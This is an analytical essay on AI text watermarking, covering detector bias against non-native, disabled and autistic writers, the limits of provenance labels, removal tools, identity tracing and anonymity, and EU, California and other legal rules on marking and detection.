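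Well-prepared operations are harder to expose. Before the 2017 French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked a mix of real and fake emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. If someone did the same today and wrote the fakes with a model that marks its output, a detector might pick out the longer ones. It could not show that the remaining emails were real, and a genuine email that a campaign worker had asked Claude to polish would look like a forgery.

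## Non-native writers and others who use AI for language help

A watermark can harm a writer even when she isn't hiding her identity. For example, an engineer in Seoul might write her personal statement for a British university in Korean, have Claude translate it and submit it under her own name. The university can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, which would show only that she used AI. An admissions officer may take that as cheating or as a sign that her English is poor.

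Even if she wrote the statement in English herself, software that guesses from style could mistake her plain English for a chatbot's. A watermark detector seldom makes that mistake, but if Claude had helped with the English, it would correctly detect Claude's involvement even though every idea was hers.

### Human writing mistaken for AI

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven style detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors called 61% of the TOEFL essays AI-generated, against about 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91 (about 98%). A later review, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), attributes the 98% to a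 single detector, which overstates any one tool's error rate.

Many of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Chatbots tend to produce predictable text, and so do people with a small vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the wording of the American children's essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose from 5% to 57%.

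The samples were small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported that its tool treated non-native writers differently only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

In *Style as a Confound*, published in August 2026, Park, Jeong and Kim ran a much larger test on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, using both the original and a professionally edited version of each. Of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four of the 13 public detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1%, while six flagged at least 88%. Human editing lowered one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

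Park and colleagues applied the same untuned cut-off to all 13 detectors, which probably explains some of the extreme rates. They had no native writers for comparison and did not test commercial products, so their results cannot show whether the detectors that schools buy today still penalise non-native writers. The results do show that whether an honest author is flagged can depend on the detector used.

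### Which kinds of help leave a mark

A watermark depends on who chose the words, so Anthropic says that a translation carries it in full, while a grammar correction may not leave a detectable one. The table applies this to common requests.

| Request | Who chooses the words | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the spelling | The writer | Almost none |
| Fix grammar and punctuation | Mostly the writer | Weak, often undetectable |
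| Make it sound more natural | Both | Grows with the number of changes |
| Translate my text | Claude | Full |
| Write it for me | Claude | Full |

The detector therefore cannot distinguish the engineer's translated statement from one that Claude invented. Another applicant could have Claude invent a statement in Korean and then translate it into English with a tool that adds no mark. Translation usually destroys a text watermark, so the detector would probably find nothing, and only the engineer, who did her own thinking, would have to explain herself.

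Using AI to proofread is less safe than Anthropic's explanation might suggest, and the company's support page warns that proofread text can carry a mark. In *Watermark in the Classroom*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a Gumbel-max watermark to the output of a small open model that was told to correct only the spelling and grammar in essays. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of unassisted writing, the detector flagged 4% of the untouched essays and 25.5% of the corrected ones. The rate for Claude may be much lower, because small models may change more than they are told to and a provider could use a stricter threshold. But a student who kept to a grammar-only rule could still be flagged.

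The same permission also leaves a stronger watermark in some students' work than in others'. Xie and colleagues compared essays by native and non-native writers and found that, under identical instructions, the model changed more of the non-native writers' words. The extra changes gave the watermark more places to attach. In *Silent Discrimination*, a summary of related research, Xie calls the result a "digital accent".

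### Correcting for the accent

A teacher could compare each new essay with earlier ones whose authors followed the rules. If k of n earlier essays carry a mark at least as strong as the new one, the new essay gets the value

u = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 earlier essays are marked at least as strongly as the new one, u is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, and a teacher who flags values up to 0.05 would flag the new essay. If the earlier essays are comparable with the new one, this threshold flags at most 5% of students who obey the rules, however much AI help the rules allow.

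The guarantee fails when most of the earlier essays come from native writers. When Xie and colleagues built a comparison set from 385 native essays and five non-native ones, the method wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-native essays that had received only the permitted grammar correction. Giving more weight to the scores typical of non-native writers cut this to 6.4–9.7%, depending on the formula.

To do that, the teacher has to know who is a non-native writer. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Flagged?* that sorting people by background to treat them fairly raises its own privacy problem. The teacher would also need a numerical score from the provider, since a yes or no cannot be ranked.

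### Dyslexia, autism and other disabilities

Someone with dyslexia who uses Claude only to fix spelling is fairly safe from detection. When Claude changes "definately" to "definitely", only one spelling is correct, so the key cannot affect the choice and the correction adds no signal. But if someone dictates disordered notes and asks for a finished letter, Claude chooses most of the words and the letter carries a strong mark. The same is true when a person with a brain injury or a severe tremor types a few key points and has Claude write the rest.

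The writers who need the most help get the strongest marks. Disabled writers may have to disclose a private diagnosis to explain the mark to an employer, even though the mark contains no information about them. There seems to be no published study of how often watermarks flag disabled writers' work.

Autistic writers report that readers and software mistake their prose for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe a professor accused of writing emails with AI and a student who blamed her "formulaic" style for a similar accusation. They tested whether autistic people's writing is misclassified more often by running a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums as AI-generated. When they cut every post to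 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

The gap was statistically significant but small, about 40 or 50 extra flags per 10,000 posts. The study also inferred diagnoses from the forum, and its detector is old. What appears to be the same detector flagged 93% of the pre-ChatGPT manuscripts in the test by Park and colleagues. The contrast suggests that the kind of writing can affect such software's results far more than the writer's neurology.

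### What a flag means in a pool of applicants

Suppose the British university receives 1,000 personal statements. Its rules let applicants use AI to translate and polish their statements but not to write them. Claude wrote 100 from a prompt and translated or heavily reworked another 150 that applicants had written themselves. The other 750 applicants did not use Claude. The detector flags 90% of the statements Claude worked on and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

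It will flag 90 of the forbidden statements, 135 of the permitted ones and about 7.5 that Claude never touched, or 232.5 in all. The chance that a flagged statement went through Claude is 225 / 232.5, or about 97%. In general, if s is the share of texts that Claude processed, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance is

s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

The table keeps d at 90% and varies the other two.

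| Share processed by Claude | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 16% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 97% | 75% |

A flag is weak evidence when few people use the system or when the detector often makes mistakes. A watermark detector with a well-tested threshold can stay in the first two columns, but some of the style detectors above would be worse than the third column.

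A flag does not show whether an applicant broke the rules. Of the 232.5 flagged statements, only 90, or about 39%, came from applicants who did. An officer who rejected everyone the detector flagged would be wrong about three times in five, even though the detector was right 97% of the time.

The mistakes would mainly affect non-native writers. Suppose 400 of the applicants are non-native and 600 are native, and 10% of each group broke the rules by having Claude write the statement. Of the 150 who used permitted help, 120 are non-native. The detector flags about 37% of non-native applicants and 14% of native ones, although both groups cheated equally often and the detector's error rates are the same for both. Of the flagged non-native applicants, 25% broke the rules, compared with 63% of the flagged native applicants.

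If the university banned all AI help, the flags would be easier to interpret, since 97% of them would point to a breach. But the ban would hurt non-native applicants far more than others. Outside education, using AI may not break any rule. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, notes that the EU's disclosure duty for text on matters of public interest does not automatically cover ordinary marketing or messages to individual clients.

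### OpenAI's stigma argument

OpenAI had a working text watermark long before it used one. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2024) quoted.

In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI explained why it was still weighing alternatives to its text watermark. It described the watermark as highly accurate but easy to defeat, for instance by having another model reword the text. It also said its research suggested that the watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, for instance by stigmatizing non-native English speakers who rely on AI to help them write. It added that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags across a large volume of text.

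The stigma argument was convenient for a company that risked losing users to rivals without a mark, but the later experiments support it. In them, the same AI help left a stronger mark on the text of non-native writers.

The law has since changed, and OpenAI now marks ChatGPT's text in the EU, though it calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Restricting its detector to approved institutions should reduce casual accusations, but leaving the mark off by default elsewhere does little for the people OpenAI was worried about. English is an official language in only two EU countries, Ireland and Malta, so most people in the EU who use ChatGPT to write English are working in a second or third language.

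OpenAI has not shown that the uneven effect is gone. Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that no provider had published detection results by language or by group of users. Press coverage has treated the mark as a tool for catching cheats. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, began by suggesting that the days of using ChatGPT for assignments and reports might be ending.

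### Schools, journals and employers

Most evidence about how institutions treat flagged text concerns style detectors, because few people have had access to watermark detectors. In August 2023 Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector indefinitely, and other American universities did the same. However, Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used AI detectors regularly. In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, and some of the accusations may have been based on a teacher's hunch rather than a detector.

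*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* reports that detectors wrongly flagged up to about 8% of human-written medical informatics manuscripts for some types of journal. It also reports that literature reviews are especially prone to false positives, presumably because their style is formal and formulaic.

Many applicants already pay for human editing, which leaves no watermark. The company that supplied the manuscripts to Park and colleagues edited 50,971 admissions documents between 2018 and 2025. An applicant who can afford such an editor may end up with the same corrected sentences as one who uses Claude. Software that analyzes style could flag either applicant's text, but only the second applicant's could carry a watermark.

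Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press officers that using Claude to tidy or translate a release written by a person could leave Claude's mark on it. It also reported that LinkedIn was testing a button for marking posts as "AI slop" and that Substack had built in Pangram's detector. There are no comparable figures for hiring. Ordinary recruiters are not on Anthropic's list of eligible organisations, so for now most would have to rely on style software or their own suspicions.

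### Whether a reliable mark would protect these writers

A good watermark detector could spare non-native writers the guesswork of style-based detection, which has hurt them. Liang and colleagues recommended watermarking as a more reliable approach. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) ran a watermark detector on the human-written TOEFL essays that style-based detectors had wrongly flagged as AI-written, and the essays scored well below its threshold. Simple vocabulary does not raise a text's score on such a detector unless the key happens to favour those words.

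That exception could affect learners in particular, because people preparing for the same English exam often memorise the same stock phrases. A provider could check for this by testing its key on a large collection of learners' essays.

The protection also depends on how a teacher interprets a negative result. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that an essay is AI-written, and her detector finds no mark. If the detector catches 90% of AI essays, the chance falls to about 9%. If half of AI essays come from systems whose marks she cannot check, the detector catches only 45%, and the chance falls to about 36%. A suspicious teacher might then use the style software anyway.

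A learner who faced both tests would struggle to pass them. In 2023 she could avoid most false accusations by having ChatGPT enrich her vocabulary, but in the EU today that would put a watermark in her essay.

Records of how a writer worked could help clear her. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes software that logs keystrokes, pauses and revisions to distinguish composing from copying. But typing rhythm is also reliable enough to identify people, so a student who used these logs to show that she wrote her own essay would give her school a biometric record. The engineer in Seoul has simpler evidence in her Korean draft, which could help if the university asks to see it before deciding.

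## Does the public interest in provenance justify tracing users?

Watermarks can harm students and whistleblowers, while the benefit goes to readers and viewers whom synthetic content might otherwise fool. The argument for marking AI output depends on the first three premises below, and the argument for tracing users also needs the fourth.

1. Synthetic content deceives people.
2. Telling people where content came from reduces the deception.
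3. Checks of origin work often enough to matter.
4. The check has to identify the user.

### How easily people are fooled

Deepfakes are AI-made videos in which people appear to say or do things they never did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, reviewed research on how well people spot them. Accuracy depends largely on the video's quality and context. People do worse on a phone screen and when they agree with what the video shows, and they tend to overrate their skill. AI-generated pictures also fool people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, cite a generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused the stock market to dip.

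With text, readers' inability to recognise AI writing is weaker evidence of harm. A reader who mistakes a chatbot's accurate summary for a person's work still gets accurate information. False text does mislead, but its source may matter little. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports that misleading claims about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the experimenters credited the claims to a human or to an AI.

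### What a label changes

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw a post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. Every label tested lowered belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 standard deviations. The "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post.

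Those experiments used only misleading images, so they could not show how labels affect honest ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had 1,354 people rate true and false claims, some illustrated with human-made images and some with AI-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more doubtful of true claims with labelled AI images. Participants seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

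Even a blunt warning doesn't remove all of a fake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe, and a real video of an actor reading the same script. Viewers rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3. The table gives the average ratings from the second experiment, which had 34 to 48 people in each group.

| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
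|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

People who saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out gave an average of −0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). The general warning did nearly as much, but it also lowered belief in the real video, so warnings seem to work partly by making people doubt real videos too. The groups were small and the story was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the framing of the task may explain some of the remaining influence. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* also reports a modest effect, from a warning that appeared alone for at least five seconds before the video, which is much harder to miss than social media labels usually are.

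Labels on text have a similar drawback. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content (2025)* describes an experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, in which an AI label made information seem less accurate but otherwise had limited effects. Explaining why AI was used may soften the negative reaction. *Unspectacular Feed (2026)* cites research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to generated news images when told that AI was used to protect someone's privacy than when told it was used to save money.

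### How often the check works

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in early 2025, before the EU's marking duty applied. Only 38% marked their output adequately.

Marked pictures often reach viewers without a label. Indicator, a publication that studies digital deception, posted AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. Its *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts in late 2025. By March 2026, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

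These rates determine how much a viewer can learn from a missing label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine post by mistake. If it catches 67% of the AI posts, 99 of the 799 unlabelled posts are AI-made, or about 12%. At Instagram's rate, the figure is about 27%, only slightly below the 30% a viewer would assume without labels.

LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube did better in the March audit, labelling everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But in August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS found that seven of 13 AI providers had no dedicated public detector. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* adds that only one of the available detectors recognised all the images its own company's tool had made.

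For text, how strong the evidence is depends on the detector. Nemecek and colleagues ran the simplest SynthID-Text detector on unedited prose from two open models. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 39% of 200-token passages and between 56% and 59% of 400-token passages. A trained detector might do better, and Anthropic and Google have not published comparable figures for the detectors they use.

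### Removal tools and unmarked models

Days after Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, released a free program called Watermarks Remover. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* that the first version took Meyer about five hours to build. By August 19 it had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week.

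Meyer's program deletes hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Anyone can inspect Claude's text and confirm that it contains no hidden characters, so only the rewriting can affect its watermark. Rewriting often defeats such marks, but Meyer does not guarantee that his program works, and few people can use Anthropic's detector to check.

Some people will remove the mark without meaning to. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) praised Declaude, a website that rewrites chatbot prose in a plainer style. Its developer built it to remove Claude's mannerisms, but a thorough rewrite also tends to remove the watermark.

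Stars and searches show curiosity about these tools, but nobody has published figures on how much marked text goes through them. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards (2026), a specialist in internet law, predicts that most people will leave automatic labels in place while the unscrupulous evade them. She compares the rules to compulsory labels on spam, whose history she calls "hopeless".

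Using a model that adds no mark is easier still. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the EU duty covers providers of AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not the developers of the underlying models. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave out the marking step.

The third premise therefore holds for honest users and careless deceivers but is weak for determined ones. Careless deceivers are still worth catching. The man behind the food delivery hoax, for example, left Google's watermark in his fake employee badge.

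### What each purpose needs

Whether a check has to identify the user depends on who is checking and why.

| Who is checking | What they need to know | Does it require identity? |
|---|---|---|
| A reader | Whether AI made or altered the content | No |
| A platform adding labels | The same, automatically and for millions of posts | No |
| A platform facing a coordinated campaign | Whether many posts have one source | No, but it requires a link between posts |
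| An investigator of a crime | Who did it | Yes |

Knowing a user's account number does not help a reader decide whether to believe a picture of an explosion. She may want to know who vouches for the picture. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out that trust in a signed picture depends on trust in the signer. But telling her who vouches for a picture does not require tracing users, because a news agency that wants her trust can choose to sign its pictures.

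The question is harder for coordinated campaigns. A platform that suspects 500 accounts of running one romance scam would want to know whether the same chatbot account wrote all their messages. Separate keys for each user could show this, but the chatbot provider could also search its own records and close the account without telling the platform whose it was. OpenAI already looks for covert campaigns among its users.

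Investigators of fraud or child sexual abuse material need to identify a person. The 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user's data shows that a provider can respond to a targeted request without a watermark. Such requests fail when the provider has deleted the chat or never stored it, and an identity mark could help in those cases.

Suppose the police have 1,000 pieces of AI-made criminal material, and 400 came from models that add no mark and keep no records. Neither legal requests to providers nor identity marks can trace those 400. If providers can still find the conversation for 450 of the other 600, and 100 of the remaining 150 carry an intact mark, then legal requests would trace 450 pieces and identity marks would trace another 100. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no real ones.

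Many people would accept a large loss of privacy to trace another 100 accounts used in crimes against children. But tracing would identify fewer accounts as offenders learned about the marks and moved to open models, and the provider would still have to assign an identifier to every user in advance, including hundreds of millions who will never be suspects. A narrower measure would be to store conversations longer if safety filters flag them. Young and colleagues suggest giving forensic investigators access to less certain provenance signals that companies should not show the public.

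Tracing a watermark to an account also does not establish who was using the account. Edwards compares relying on a watermark to relying on a car's registration, since the registered keeper may not have been driving.

### Anonymous speech

In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets opposing a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them unsigned. The state fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. According to *Supreme Court allows distribution of anonymous pamphlets* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995), Ohio's highest court had upheld the law because its purpose was to identify people who spread false statements. The main argument for identity marks is also that they would identify such people.

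In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The Court objected that the law covered true leaflets as well as false ones, and individuals acting alone as well as candidates. It also noted that Ohio could punish fraud directly.

A US law that required an identity mark in all AI output would be at least as broad as the Ohio law in McIntyre. If someone like McIntyre asked a chatbot to tidy her leaflet, the mark would identify her even if the leaflet was truthful. But Ohio required the name in print, whereas only a key holder could read the mark, so a court might consider the mark a lighter burden. The ruling also restrains only governments, so it would not stop a company from adopting identity marks voluntarily.

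Scalia (1995) dissented in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n*, objecting that the Court had struck down a protection for elections that every state except California had in some form. He thought anonymity made wrongdoing easier by removing accountability. His argument is strongest for elections, where a lie can do damage before anyone disproves it, and is a weaker reason to mark everything a chatbot writes.

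In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Kaye (2015), the United Nations' independent expert on freedom of expression, reached a similar conclusion to the majority. He found that encryption and anonymity enable people to exercise their rights to opinion and expression and so deserve strong protection. He urged states not to make identification a condition of using online services, and accepted court-ordered decryption only case by case, under a warrant. By his standard, which does not bind governments, a request for one suspect's records could be acceptable, but a duty to put an identifier in everyone's text would not be.

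### When a mark is personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to someone who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for the organisation that can undo the code but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to do so. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, took the ruling into account in the anonymisation guidelines it adopted in July 2026.

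On this test, an account number in a watermark would be personal data for the provider, which could look up the account. It probably would not be personal data for a newspaper that could not connect the number to anyone. Police with the power to make the provider look up the account would be closer to the provider's position.

A mark made with one key shared by millions of users does not identify any of them. But once a university runs the detector on a named applicant's statement, the result is information about her, so the university would need a lawful basis for holding it and could not freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose. No court appears to have ruled on an AI watermark yet.

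### Fear of tracing and new uses

A mark can deter people from speaking out even if it never identifies anyone. A nurse who wrongly believes that Claude's watermark contains her name may decide not to write to a newspaper. Nemecek and colleagues consider it rational for users to assume the worst about a system they cannot check. A promise that outsiders cannot verify may therefore do little to reassure the people with the most to lose.

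There is little direct evidence that AI marks have this chilling effect. Some subscribers cancelled in August 2026, but the most prominent complaint was that the watermark would spoil code, and fiction writers feared for their reputations. Better evidence comes from news photographers who avoid C2PA cameras in hostile places, though they worry about metadata, which anyone can read.

People can also find new uses for marks, as they did for printer dots. Edwards worries that automated moderation will treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that a post is deceptive or unlawful, though she cites a 2026 UK parliamentary briefing that found that no major platform was filtering posts by watermark. She also expects lawyers to argue over marks in copyright and consumer cases. If marks identified users, every such dispute would give someone a reason to ask the provider for the user's name.

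### The dispute over hidden marks

Nemecek and colleagues found that users in the August backlash argued both that the watermark was useless because anyone could remove it and that it enabled surveillance because nobody could remove it. Edwards finds it strange that Google did something very similar nearly three years earlier without provoking comparable anger.

Supporters think the concerns are exaggerated. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the move towards transparency but warns of a risk. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, the blogger Goedecke argues that a company wanting to link people to their text would secretly store every response, because that is far easier than hiding an identity in the words. He is right, and this is also a reason not to build identity marks, since stored chats already serve most legitimate tracing. He also thinks testing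 a text against every user's key would be impractical, which is true for routine screening but not for a search for the author of one long text.

Others accept marks of origin but object to identity marks or to the way providers mark text. Access Now wants users to decide whether their content carries a mark. Meyer told reporters that he supports content attribution but objects that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing". He would prefer Content Credentials. Edwards prefers them too, but only for images, because text loses them when it is pasted. She thinks the EU duty would have almost no purpose if it exempted everything a human had helped to write.

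Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, rejects hidden text marks altogether. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" are different sentences. He accepts that a model trades quality against speed and cost, because all three matter to him as a user, but he does not accept a trade that serves someone else.

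Gruber describes a watermark that makes favoured words more likely, as KGW does, but SynthID-Text in its standard configuration does not change the odds. That answers most of the objection about quality if Anthropic uses that configuration, but Anthropic has not disclosed whether it does. It doesn't answer Gruber's complaint that a writing tool should not work for anyone but the writer.

Siegler, another technology writer, objects that the watermark also alters text that never leaves the chat. No reader benefits from a mark in a private conversation, but a provider cannot know which answers a user will later copy. In an earlier post, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), Gruber asked what would happen if someone quoted marked text in an essay they had otherwise written themselves. A sentence or two would be too short to detect, but several quoted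 paragraphs might be enough to get the essay flagged.

The "spymarks" essay by brand objects to secrecy and lack of control. It defines a spymark as a hidden signal that makes someone's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. It accepts standard tags in photographs and music files because owners can read, edit and delete them. Claude's text does not fit the definition well, because Anthropic has announced its watermark and a shared key can trace text only to the company. The objection about control is stronger, because Claude's users cannot turn the mark off.

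## What the law lets marks carry and who may run the detector

Users who cannot turn off a mark on AI output depend on the law to limit what it carries and who can look for it. The EU tries to keep the user's identity out of marks, while California requires an identifier but restricts what a public checking tool may show. China and India also require identifiers.

| | What the mark must convey | Who may check |
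|---|---|---|
| EU | That AI generated or altered the content | Everyone, but providers may limit text checks to verified experts |
| California | Provider, system and version, date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | Everyone, for images, video and audio |
| China | That the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number | Anyone who can read the file's metadata; platforms must |
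| India | A visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier | Large platforms must verify what users declare |

### What a mark may carry in the EU

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as AI-generated. The article does not specify what the mark contains or who gets the detector. Two documents from mid-2026 supply the detail. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) sets out the measures companies commit to when they sign it. The European Commission (2026) then issued guidelines on how it interprets the article.

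Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate in July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). A company that follows the code has a recognised way to show that it obeys the law, though authorities can still investigate. Breaking the law can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

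The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives December 2 as the deadline for systems already on the market when the duty took effect in August. The duty has therefore covered both old and new systems since this week.

Under the code, files that support metadata must carry both a watermark and a signed record of whether AI generated or altered them. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, but a Word document or a PDF needs both. The code encourages companies to add their name, the name of the system and the time of generation. It tells them to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, and encourages them to put any they include in a separate field. A newsroom could then delete a source's name without removing the AI record.

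The code encourages a timestamp but does not specify how precise it should be. In the earlier example of ten million pictures a day, a time given to the second left about 116 candidates, while a time given to the hour would leave about 417,000. A reader would learn nearly as much from the rounded time, and searching the provider's records for one user would be far harder.

The code does not list what a watermark may contain, but the guidelines fill most of that gap. They state that the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator to mark or detect content. Putting an account number in a watermark, or using a separate key for each account, would be hard to reconcile with this.

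This protection is limited because guidelines express the Commission's view, and only the courts can settle what the law means. The sentence about creators is also limited to processing "for the purpose of marking and detection". A provider could argue that a second hidden signal served another purpose, such as investigating fraud. The provider would then need a separate legal basis under the GDPR and would normally have to tell users about the signal.

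The code treats stored outputs as an optional supplement to marks. A company that logs outputs for detection must respect the protection of journalists' sources, give users control over what it logs and for how long, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. These limits appear to cover only logs kept for detection, so they would not apply to the ordinary chat history that linked the mayor's anonymous threat to an account.

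### Text that EU law does not require providers to mark

The guidelines exempt spellchecking, grammar correction and AI translation, because these do not substantially change what the person wrote. They also exempt source code and assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into a form other people can understand. Summaries and rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning of a text still need a mark.

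Anthropic watermarks all text that supported models write. The engineer in Seoul who had Claude translate her personal statement would therefore have a marked translation, although EU law did not require the mark. A university would be wrong to treat the watermark as a sign that the EU counts a text as AI-generated.

The guidelines don't forbid providers from marking exempt text. If a provider switched the watermark off for translations, cheats could remove the mark by having the model translate an essay it had written, which may be why a provider would rather mark everything.

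### Who may check in the EU

According to the guidelines, a mark that nobody can detect does not satisfy Article 50(2). Under the code, a company must make its detector available free of charge, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. It can do this by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests.

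For plain text, a company may restrict the detector to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The code's examples of such users are mostly the public-interest groups that Anthropic admits, such as the police and the media. They do not include employers.

This restriction exists because text detectors are less reliable and may mislead the public, not because of privacy. Employers cannot demand access today, but the restriction must end once better detectors become the norm. A provider that followed the code would then have to open its text detector to everyone, including employers who wanted to test their staff's emails.

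Another rule makes large-scale checking easier by requiring companies to always give the expert groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". Read literally, this stops a provider from capping requests from a police force that wants to test every public post in a country. But the code also lets providers attach "appropriate access controls and safeguards" to text detection, and a provider could argue that a cap is one of them. Bontcheva and colleagues do not explain which provision takes precedence.

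In its guidelines, the Commission goes further and calls for standard detectors that anyone can build and that ideally run on the user's own device. It accepts a company's private detection service only until such a standard exists. Like a published key, these detectors would allow private checks, but they would also help forgers and make mass scanning impossible to limit. The EU's long-term aim would therefore protect people who check text while leaving the people whose writing they check less protected.

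Until then, the code limits what a detection service may keep. The company must delete the submitted content immediately after the check and use it for nothing else, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse. Google keeps a fingerprint of each file for 24 hours, which would need one of those exceptions. The code also encourages methods that send the company only a derivative of the content that does not reveal its meaning. VOW, the prototype that disguises each group of words before sending it, works this way.

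### Finding the right detector

By February 2, 2027, companies that signed the code must make sure readers don't have to try every company's detector in turn. The three main ways to do this affect privacy differently.

A common request format would let one checking program send the same text to several companies. The newspaper's memo would then reach more companies, unless the program disguised it first. If a group of companies ran a single detector, only one organisation would receive the memo, but that organisation would see everybody's checks.

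The third option is a signpost, a second mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use. A signpost in text would undo much of the restriction on text detectors. The hospital looking for the author of an anonymous letter could narrow its suspects to the staff who use Claude, even without access to Anthropic's detector.

The measure does not exempt text. It requires "safeguards against misuse risks creation", but the technical conditions it specifies concern traffic, confidentiality and the strength of other watermarks. A company that wanted to protect anonymous writers could choose one of the other options for text and use signposts only in pictures.

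### California's public tool

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) required large providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free public tool that reads it. The law does not require marks in text. The legislature's *AB 853* (2025) postponed the start to August 2026. SB 1000, which became law and took effect on September 30, 2026, extends the duty to every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state, whatever its size (CalMatters, 2026).

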